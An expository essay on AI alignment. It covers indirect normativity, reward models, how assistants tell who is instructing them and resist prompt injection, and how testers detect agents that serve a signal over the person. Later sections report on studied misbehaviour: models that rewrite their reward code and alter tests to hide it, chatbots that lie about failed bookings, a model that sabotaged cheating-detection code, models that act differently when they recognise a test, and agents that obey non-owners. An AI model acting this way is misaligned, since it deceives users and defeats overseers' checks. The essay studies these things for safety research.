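Bostrom used the term *indirect normativity* for specifying what an AI should value by describing how to find out, for example by asking what someone would want under ideal conditions. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations.

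Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to express this mathematically. His utility function, U, combines H, a mathematical model of one person's brain, and T, an ideal computer with unlimited computing power that the modelled person operates through a terminal. The person can think for as long as they like, create a pleasant place to live, and simulate colleagues or entire civilisations to help. The process eventually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

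An AI in the real world can affect the result of an imaginary computation because the people inside the computation have enough computing power to simulate the AI and see how it behaves. If they decide to output a high number only when the AI treats the real world well, the AI has a reason to treat it well.

All this depends on H being the right person. Christiano's method starts from a record of measurements of a real brain, including its inputs and outputs, and searches for the simplest programs that reproduce it. The method doesn't have to define a person, a body or a mind, but the record could be too short to identify Alice. Suppose a full description of her brain takes 10¹⁴ bits, about one for each connection between neurons, and the record contains 10¹². At least 99 per cent of the details of H would then come from the preference for simple programs, and H might be a rather generic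 human who matched Alice on the day of the scan.

A longer record wouldn't be enough, because very different programs can reproduce it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several that predict what a human will type:

- a program that simulates the human and their immediate surroundings;
- one that simulates the whole Earth;
- one that simulates the universe from its beginning and finds this human in it;
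- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

A preference for short programs ignores how long they run, so the preferred program might be one that reproduces the record by simulating the whole universe. Stating the laws of physics and an address could take fewer bits than describing every connection in Alice's head. Christiano (2011) had already discussed this danger in *Hazards for formal specifications*. Such a program doesn't separate Alice from the rest of the universe, so it gives the designer no obvious way to put her at the terminal and see how she responds, as U requires.

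The different universe is worse because, as in the simulation argument, its inhabitants could output whatever suited them once the record ended. The scanner could cause a more ordinary error. If it distorted the record in a regular way, the best-fitting program would describe Alice and the scanner together, and the distortion would keep affecting "her" thoughts for as long as she reflected.

Even the right H might give the wrong answer. In a discussion of Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader suggested that a person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might go mad, or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let the person make the box very comfortable. Another reader thought comfort was the danger, since someone with perfect control over their surroundings might never get round to the question.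 Christiano himself raised the possibility that people who realised they were hypothetical would come to care more about hypothetical people, and might then use the AI to benefit themselves instead of the living Alice.

The AI can't run the process, so it has to reason about the result. Christiano argued that this could be enough to avoid obvious disasters, because people can tell that U would give torture a low score, and an equally capable AI could work this out or ask them. A reader replied with a thought experiment in which the designers define H by a scrambled code for the brain measurements, which only an impossibly long search could unscramble. People would still know that U would give torture a low score, because they knew whose brain it was, but the AI couldn't learn this from the formula. An exact definition can therefore still give the AI very little guidance, at least until the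 AI connects the formula with the people around it.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises the proposal for formalising how to hand the work to simulated humans without explaining how they would do it. That seems fair, although handing over the work was the aim. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution and told readers they wouldn't want to run an AI with it. In his later work on approval, he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which would leave less time for Hugh's values to change. Leake's QACI also stays closer to ordinary life, since it uses what someone would have written in an altered past week.

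### Reward models and AI judges

Developers already use predicted approval to train language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out a research programme for building agents that behave as their users intend. The central component is a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's feedback and then supplies the reward during training. Typically, people compare pairs of responses and the network learns a score r for each response, so that:

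probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores one point more than response B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The network can then score millions of responses that nobody has read.

A reward model usually predicts the approval of people other than those the assistant will serve. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, they employed about 40 contractors to write and judge responses. Their reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 per cent of the time. This is respectable, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. But if Alice used an assistant trained this way, the combined preferences of about 40 strangers would stand in for her approval.

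Selection makes the errors worse. Suppose an assistant writes 100 equally good drafts, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The draft with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is, even if nobody tried to exploit the model, because it is the draft whose score was too high by the largest amount.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones on its judgements. When they picked the best of many responses according to a small model, the large model's score roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the responses away from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The large model's score therefore rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, and is back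 where it started at α/β. The small model's score keeps rising throughout.

Developers also use language models as judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of comparisons in which neither chose a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. It also tended to favour longer answers and could change its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares responses using its interpretation of written principles, so even a perfect judge wouldn't be predicting what Alice would say.

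### How well digital twins match people

A reward model could be trained for Alice alone, but the main difficulty would be that her past choices cover few of the things she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Alice wants her sister to be healthy and thinks the damp in her sister's flat is harmful, a model could infer that she would approve a letter about the damp, even though she has never written one.

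In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested such twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The twins matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. People matched their own answers 81 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the twins were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only basic demographic facts scored 71 per cent on the same scale. The interview twins did less well on economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, where their correlation with people's choices was 0.66.

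Results from a larger panel were less encouraging. In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each, so that other researchers could build twins from them. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then compared panel members with their twins in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but the average correlation between their answers and those of their human counterparts was only about 0.2.

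These figures are compatible because people often agree. If nine in ten people approve of something, a program that always answers "approve" is 90 per cent accurate without using any information about individuals. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, and a correlation of 0.2 means they account for about 4 per cent of that variation. Detailed personal information improved the correlation, but twins built from demographic facts alone were about as accurate.

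Alice's designer should give more weight to the correlation. A twin that approves every polite letter will usually be right, because Alice approves most polite letters. But she needs the assistant to identify the ones that she would reject and most other people would approve.

### Facts the stand-in doesn't have

Predicted approval has the advantage that nobody can change it by bribing, threatening or tiring the human after the model is fitted. If an assistant relies on a model of Alice that it fitted last month, a thief gains nothing by forcing her to type "approve". But if the model is wrong about her, it will be wrong in the same way every time, and it can't alert the assistant to the mistake as Alice herself could.

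A predicted human also can't notice anything for itself. Suppose Alice's landlord dies on Tuesday and she hears about it from a neighbour. The living Alice would stop the angry letter at once. The predicted Alice will approve it unless someone adds the death to the description of the situation, and the assistant usually writes that description. Christiano's question supposes that Hugh "understood the current situation", so much depends on who explains it to him. Even if an assistant can't deceive Alice afterwards, it could mislead the predicted Alice beforehand by leaving out the landlord's death.

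If the keyboard Alice uses to correct an approval-directed assistant breaks, the assistant has a reason to repair it only if the predicted Alice would rate the repair highly. She probably would, but a predicted Alice who had reflected for a thousand years might not think she needed the keyboard.

Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes want Arthur to consult him even when Arthur knows what Hugh would say, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows. Alice could check drafts at random, as with the oracle. But if the stand-in were wrong about 5 per cent of 1,000 drafts, checking ten of them would have only a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the 50 mistakes. Checking a hundred would almost certainly find some, but Alice would have to read a tenth of her letters.

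## How present-day assistants tell who is instructing them

Checking drafts protects Alice only if the assistant can recognise her verdict. Most current assistants are language models, for which "the user" is a labelled stretch of text.

### Role markers

A language model processes a conversation as one long sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The application that runs the model joins the messages and puts a special marker before each one to show its *role*. If Alice types "send draft 15", her words follow the marker for a user's message. If the assistant fetches an email from her landlord, the email follows the marker for the output of a *tool*, a program the model can call. The model receives nothing from Alice except tokens, and even a photograph of her is converted to them.

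The application sets each message's role, so the role marker shows only where the application put the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines a user message as input from an end user or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Businesses that build applications on these models can send messages in any sequence of roles, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. In such an application, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the business, or how the text relates to anything that person typed.

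A marker has authority only because models are trained to give it authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one such training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained a model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When a lower-ranking message conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. The model also resisted kinds of attack it had not seen in training.

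This protection is weaker than the protection a computer gives its files. An operating system blocks unauthorised programs from writing in Alice's log, but a language model processes text from every role through the same network and has only a learned tendency to treat some of it as orders.

### Whose instructions count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names three kinds of principal in *Claude's new constitution*: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the end users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document introduced there, gives Anthropic the most authority. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. The ranking isn't strict, because operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Someone's role in the conversation determines which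 kind of principal they are, so another AI can be Claude's user.

OpenAI ranks instructions rather than people. Its levels, from the top, are:

- root: fixed rules in the Model Spec itself, which no message can override;
- system: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary between products;
- developer: instructions from the business that built the application;
- user: instructions from the end user;
- guideline: defaults that the context can override;
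- no authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier, so Alice's order on Tuesday overrides her order on Monday. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found the ranking of levels fundamentally unchanged. However, OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk.

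Both companies expect people to lie about who they are. Anthropic wants Claude to assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic. If a user's message includes unverified text that is presented as the operator's, Claude should trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less strict when the text asks for more caution, because it would accept that request from a user anyway, so it matters less who wrote it. For example, Alice's assistant could stop sending letters at anyone's request, but should want better evidence before it stops showing them to her. Accepting requests for caution can still do harm, since an impostor could hold back a letter that had to go out that day.

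Pasted text is harder, because it arrives in the user's own message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for private data and forward it. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user wants that instruction followed. The instruction would have had no authority if the user had put the article in quotation marks, but without them the model has to guess where the user's words end. Anthropic similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in an email as a fact about the email, and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

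When Claude directs other AI agents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information. Anthropic adds that if an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Alice's log is the same kind of report. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an assistant and any agents it employs to keep to an agreed *scope*, which specifies what they may do, what they may spend and when they must stop. It also warns that asking for confirmation too often could teach people to confirm everything automatically, as Alice began to do after many trivial drafts.

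A compromised AI company is the most difficult case, since the company is at the top of the ranking. Anthropic says that its authority belongs to its official decision-making processes, so an employee who secretly retrains Claude doesn't have it. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist being shut down, which limits the damage if the evidence is false. OpenAI's root rules come only from its published document, so a system message announcing a special testing mode cannot switch them off. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version of the document also tells the model to report signs that someone has compromised its oversight. Neither approach would work against a thief who had the model's parameters and could retrain it to ignore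 the rules.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies on more than 100 statements from the companies' own specifications, using the companies' models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The statements covered conduct in general, so this figure doesn't measure how often models obey the wrong person.

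### Mistaking one speaker for another

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a model will read, in the hope that it will follow them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether models identify a role by its marker or by the style of the writing. The experiment presented the same text with the correct markers, with no markers, and inside tool-output markers, then measured which role the models' internal activity assigned to it. If the models had relied on the markers, a user's words inside tool markers would have registered as 0 per cent user and 100 per cent tool. But style outweighed the markers, and the words still registered as a user's.

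The effect was stronger still for text in a model's own style, which the experiment tested using each model's own writing. A person who finds a strange note in their diary can try to remember writing it, but a model looking back over a conversation usually has only the text and its marker. If it disregards the marker, it may mistake a document's words for its own earlier reasoning.

*IHEval* (Zhihan Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks, some of which put instructions of different rank in conflict. The best open model tested resolved 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Yilin Geng and colleagues, 2025) gave six models simple conflicts, such as incompatible formatting instructions. Claims of social authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than whether an instruction appeared in the system message or the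 user's message. A stranger's claim to be Alice's solicitor could therefore influence a model more than the marker in front of Alice's own words.

In 2026, Chuan Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on conflicting instructions, which they kept adapting to its weaknesses. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once. If an assistant independently misjudged each hostile message 6 per cent of the time, somebody who sent 40 would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

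*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes what such mistakes look like when the model can act. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with AI agents that had email accounts, a chat service, files and a lasting memory. Some researchers behaved normally and others tried to cause trouble. The paper reports eleven cases, including ones where agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, accepted a false identity, or said they had finished a task when they hadn't. Shapira and colleagues trace several of the cases to agents having no dependable representation of whom they serve and whom they merely talk to, which is a more basic fault than a badly worded rule. Eleven chosen cases can't show how often such failures happen.

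### Signatures and delegation

Ordinary software can enforce some limits without relying on the model's judgement. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks uses that its rules forbid. Under this design, the landlord's email could supply an address but couldn't add a step to the plan. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. It doesn't verify that the request itself came from the user.

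A *digital signature* can provide evidence about that. Alice has a secret number called a private key, k, and publishes a matching public key. Her device combines k with a message m to produce a signature:

σ = Sign(k, m)

Anyone with the public key can check that σ matches m, but making σ requires k unless someone has broken the scheme. If the assistant's software accepts only signed approvals, it would reject both the "approved" that the fault wrote for draft 13 and any approval an assistant added by editing the log. The signed message must include the draft's text and a number that never repeats, or somebody could reuse the approval of draft 12.

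The signature σ is calculated only from the key k and the message m. In common schemes such as Ed25519, Alice and a thief who has copied her key would produce exactly the same σ for the same message. Other schemes add a random number, but the device generates it regardless of who is holding the device. The person checking sees only the message, the signature and the public key, and no test of these can distinguish Alice from the thief. A signature therefore proves only that someone had the use of the key. Even if Alice did sign, it doesn't prove that she read what she signed, since software that controls her screen could show her one draft and have her sign another.

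*Authenticated delegation* uses signatures in the other direction, to show outsiders that an agent is acting for someone. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that builds on the systems people already use to log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent, with limits on what it may do. The landlord's bank could check all three before accepting a payment from Alice's assistant, and Alice could cancel the authorisation. This would make agents more accountable, but the bank would learn only that whoever controlled Alice's account authorised the agent.

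### Connecting an account to a person

In *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, Achille and Soatto (2022) ask whether any system can tie a physical thing, such as a person, to a digital identity, such as her accounts and passwords. A person could be observed in endlessly many ways, from every angle and in every light, but the system has only finitely many observations. Achille and Soatto use a procedure that E. M. Gold published in 1967, in which the system lists all the candidates and always guesses the first one that fits everything it has observed.

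Suppose the list is a photograph of Alice, a video recording of her, and Alice. The photograph is ruled out as soon as she moves. The recording is ruled out when something happens that it doesn't contain, and from then on the guess is correct and never changes. A passive observer, which takes whatever it receives, may never see such an event. Achille and Soatto conclude that it cannot establish the link, however much data it collects, and will always be a step behind the attacker. An active observer can ask Alice to turn her head or pick up a red mug, so in theory it can establish the link in finite time.

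Even then, nobody outside the system can generally know that it has succeeded. The guess may have stopped changing because it is right, or because the next revealing observation hasn't come yet, so the checks have to continue. The result assumes that an impostor would differ from Alice in some observation the system could make, but it sets no useful limit on how long finding that observation might take. A live forgery might therefore pass every test Alice is willing to take. Active checks help more with vision than with sound, which is a reason to prefer a video call to a telephone call.

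Most assistants are closer to the passive observer, since they read what the application sends. They can ask questions, but the answers come through the same application.

| Check | What it establishes | Who else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| User marker | The application put the text in the user's place | Anyone at Alice's open laptop |
| Password | Someone knew the password | Anyone who has learned it |
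| Signature | Someone had the use of the key | A thief, or a program running on her device |
| Signature from a key that a fingerprint unlocks | A registered finger touched the device | Someone who forces Alice to touch it |
| Requests over live video | Someone who looks like Alice responded | A good enough forgery, or someone giving Alice orders off camera |

These checks are probably enough for ordinary letters. Banks move large sums on similar evidence, and they can often reverse a mistake or compensate the customer. The checks work because somebody has already registered the account, the key and the fingerprint as Alice's, so the software never has to represent what Alice is, which is the hardest part of the problem. They also trace an instruction back only as far as her body, so they can't detect whether someone has threatened her or whether the assistant has worn her down. An assistant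 whose objective was to obtain valid signatures would still have a reason to get hold of her key.

The developers' documents go beyond credentials and also cover what the person wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI considers a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The assistant may point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. If Alice insists on sending her angry letter to the landlord, the assistant should send it, but it can identify her as the one insisting only by the marker and the credentials.

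## Testing whether an agent follows the person or the signal

As long as the log is right, an assistant that serves the log behaves just like one that serves Alice, so a tester can't tell them apart by watching them handle ordinary letters, however many there are. The tester needs a case where Alice wants one thing and the log shows another, such as a letter with a forged approval. Suppose an assistant that serves Alice would hold back such a letter 95 times in 100, and one that serves the log would do so 5 times in 100. If the assistant holds back one such letter, the odds that it serves Alice rather than the log rise by a factor of 19.

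### Breaking one step at a time

The tester lists the physical steps between Alice's wish and the reward, breaks one while leaving the others working, and records what the assistant does.

| What the tester does | What the assistant can find out | If it follows Alice | If it follows a later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "reject" to "approved" in the log | The keyboard's own record reads "reject" | Holds the letter and reports the fault | Sends the letter |
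| Has a colleague type "approve" at Alice's desk | Alice's calendar puts her on a flight | Holds the letter until it can reach her | Sends the letter |
| Has an actor threaten Alice, with her agreement, until she types "approve" | The microphone picks up the threat | Checks with her in private | Sends the letter |
| Has the assistant summarise a letter Alice would reject | The whole letter | Mentions the part she would dislike | Leaves that part out |
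| Lets the assistant edit the log | Which entries it could change | Leaves them alone | Writes "approved" |

The assistant must be able to discover the fault, because if it could see only the log, it would send the letter regardless of whom it served. Breaking one step at a time matters because each break separates the part of the chain before it from the part after it. An assistant that notices the altered log may still be following the keyboard rather than the person, which only the test with the colleague can reveal.

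The tester should also break each step in the opposite direction, for example by changing "approve" to "rejected", because an assistant that stops whenever anything looks odd would pass every test with a forged approval. When the log wrongly reads "rejected", an assistant that serves Alice should ask her about it, since she is waiting for her letter to go out.

A failure can also be an honest mistake. When Anthropic reviews transcripts of models that sabotaged AI research, it distinguishes harm a model missed from harm it recognised and went ahead with, because the two need different safeguards. Its reviewers consider what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

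The tester has to repeat these tests whenever the assistant gains new abilities, because an assistant that can't edit the log will pass the last test in the table whatever its objective is.

### Rewards stored in blocks

In most simulated worlds, an agent can't touch its own reward, so nobody can observe whether it would tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection. The agent walks around a three-dimensional world collecting apples, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor. A program moves one block to record each new reward. The agent can push, carry or throw either block, which changes the number it receives. Moving one of them spoils a single reading, while moving the other also spoils every later reading.

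This makes tampering easy to measure as the difference between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read. The measure doesn't show whether the agent moved a block on purpose, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with one that has no reason to tamper.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.

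### Feedback about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a remedy. In *decoupled approval*, the agent takes one action and receives feedback about another. Each step of training works like this:

- in state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about;
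- a supervisor gives k an approval score, δ(s, k), which takes account of its long-term effects;
- the agent reads δ(s, k) + c, where c is whatever a has done to the recorded number;
- training adjusts the probability of k according to the number the agent read.

Suppose Alice's assistant is equally likely to write a good letter, which deserves a score of 1, or to edit the log, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the log records. With ordinary feedback, the log records 1 for the letter and 10 for the edit, so the assistant learns to edit the log. With decoupled feedback, a question about the letter gets a score of 1 if the assistant has just written a letter and 11 if it has just edited the log, for an average of 6. A question about the edit gets 0 or 10 in the same two cases, for an average of 5. The letter's average is higher by 1, which is the difference between the scores the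 two actions deserve.

Uesato and colleagues proved that this cancellation holds on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to every score. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for the method to work. They compared several agents on the apple task:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
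| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

*Q-learning* estimates how good each action is, while a *policy gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is roughly the rate of moving them by accident. The best decoupled agent matched that rate.

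Much of the improvement came from using approval at all. These agents optimize only the approval for their current action, so they have no incentive to cross the room to reach a block. Those that received feedback on the action they took gathered apples until they happened to come near a block, then picked it up. Decoupling the feedback from the action taken removed most of the remaining incentive to pick up blocks.

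The tampering detector shows why one round of tests isn't enough. It caught every previously unseen case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

The experiment favored decoupled approval in two ways. First, the supervisor was a network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, so it could accurately rate how useful each action was. Second, moving a block affects the score for every question equally, as the proof requires. Suppose Alice's assistant could instead alter the log to add 10 only to scores for editing the log. Questions about editing would still average 5, but questions about the letter would average 1, and the assistant would learn to edit. Persuasion often works this way, since an argument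 can make Alice approve of one thing without making her approve of everything.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In 2017, Everitt and others proved that no agent can do well in general if there are no limits on how its reward may be corrupted, and suggested giving agents richer information about the reward channel. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave language models such information as a single verified record. It found that models can state the right reasoning and still choose the immediate reward. A tester should therefore record what the assistant does with the letter, as well as whether it can explain that the log is wrong.

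### Language models that tamper

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small dishonesties lead to larger ones. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, starting with flattering users about politics and progressing to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that hadn't been through the series never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

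Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this result required a carefully designed series of tasks and that the tampering was very rare. They studied a more ordinary situation, in which a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

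In another task, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. A tester who tried it with 50 randomly chosen users would have had a 36 per cent chance of including none of the users it encouraged this way.

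The remedies sometimes made the problem harder to see. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, the chatbot scored better on standard tests of flattery and toxicity but remained about as harmful to the users it targeted. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

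A tester also needs to know when a good-looking result is false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, provides four text datasets for testing this. Each example includes several measurements of whether a good outcome occurred. The task is to use a language model that can predict the measurements to determine whether they are all positive because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. Alice's engineer would face the same task if the log, a confirmation email and a voice recording all indicated approval.

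Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple ones on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible score. The examples are also fixed, whereas an agent in training can adapt to a detector, as the agent in the apple world did. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* therefore recommends training an agent and measuring its success more directly.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating in the company's real training environments for programming. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending a program early with the exit code for success, and then trained it in environments where these tricks worked. The developers wanted working programs, but the reward signal came from passing tests, and the model followed the signal. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers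 asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues, discussed earlier, teaches a model that the signal rewards something different from what the person wants. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the developer's leaders want honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at any cost. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference indicates whether the model follows the grader or the leaders.

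They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
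| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy. Its behaviour differed by 78 percentage points between the two beliefs, compared with 16 for the early version.

The method also distinguished ordinary models from versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat at programming. The test was a harmless choice between two ways of writing a loop in Python. The grader's supposed preference shifted the choice by 33 points in an ordinary model and 86 points in the version that cheated, averaged over cases where that preference conflicted with users, leaders or an invented European law. In another pair of models, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

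Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leaders or the users. It correctly identified the first two, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They offer reasonable explanations, including that this model had learned its role least well. However, this model is the closest of the three to an assistant that serves Alice, so the method could wrongly suggest that such an assistant serves its grader. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The change between the early and late versions is more convincing than either version's score, since a bias in the documents would have affected both scores.

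### What 300 clean results are worth

Suppose the assistant passes 300 independent tests with forged log entries. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If there are no failures in n tests, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests.

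That could be too weak to catch rare but serious failures. Denison and colleagues trained a model that rewrote its reward in about 0.14 per cent of trials. A tester who ran only 300 trials would have had a 66 per cent chance of never seeing this happen.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as the ones that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one forged entry are closer to a single case. Testing 300 forged log entries also puts no upper bound on how often the assistant would obey a thief at the keyboard or mislead Alice in a summary, because those failures happen at other steps.

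### Models that recognise a test

The second assumption fails if the assistant can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but follows a forged log 5 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It would mistake only about 30 of the 300 tests for real situations, and it would have a 21 per cent chance of passing them all. If it did, the tester would put the failure rate below 1 per cent when it was really 5 per cent.

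This already happens to some extent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has influenced alignment test results. Ivanov, in *igor ivanov's shortform*, relays a report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

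Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing dangerous ones. Such a failure may reveal more about what the model thought the test rewarded than about what it would do with real users.

Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs by training partly because models could detect simpler tests. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models sided with the user because they expected the real grader to reward that. Such a model appears to follow the person in order to get the signal. Even the contrastive method may stop working if future models notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

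Looking inside the model can help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is better evidence that the representation mattered than its presence alone.

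A model may also consider how a test or training task will affect it. Højmark and Newman (October 2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding how to act in what it believed was training. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

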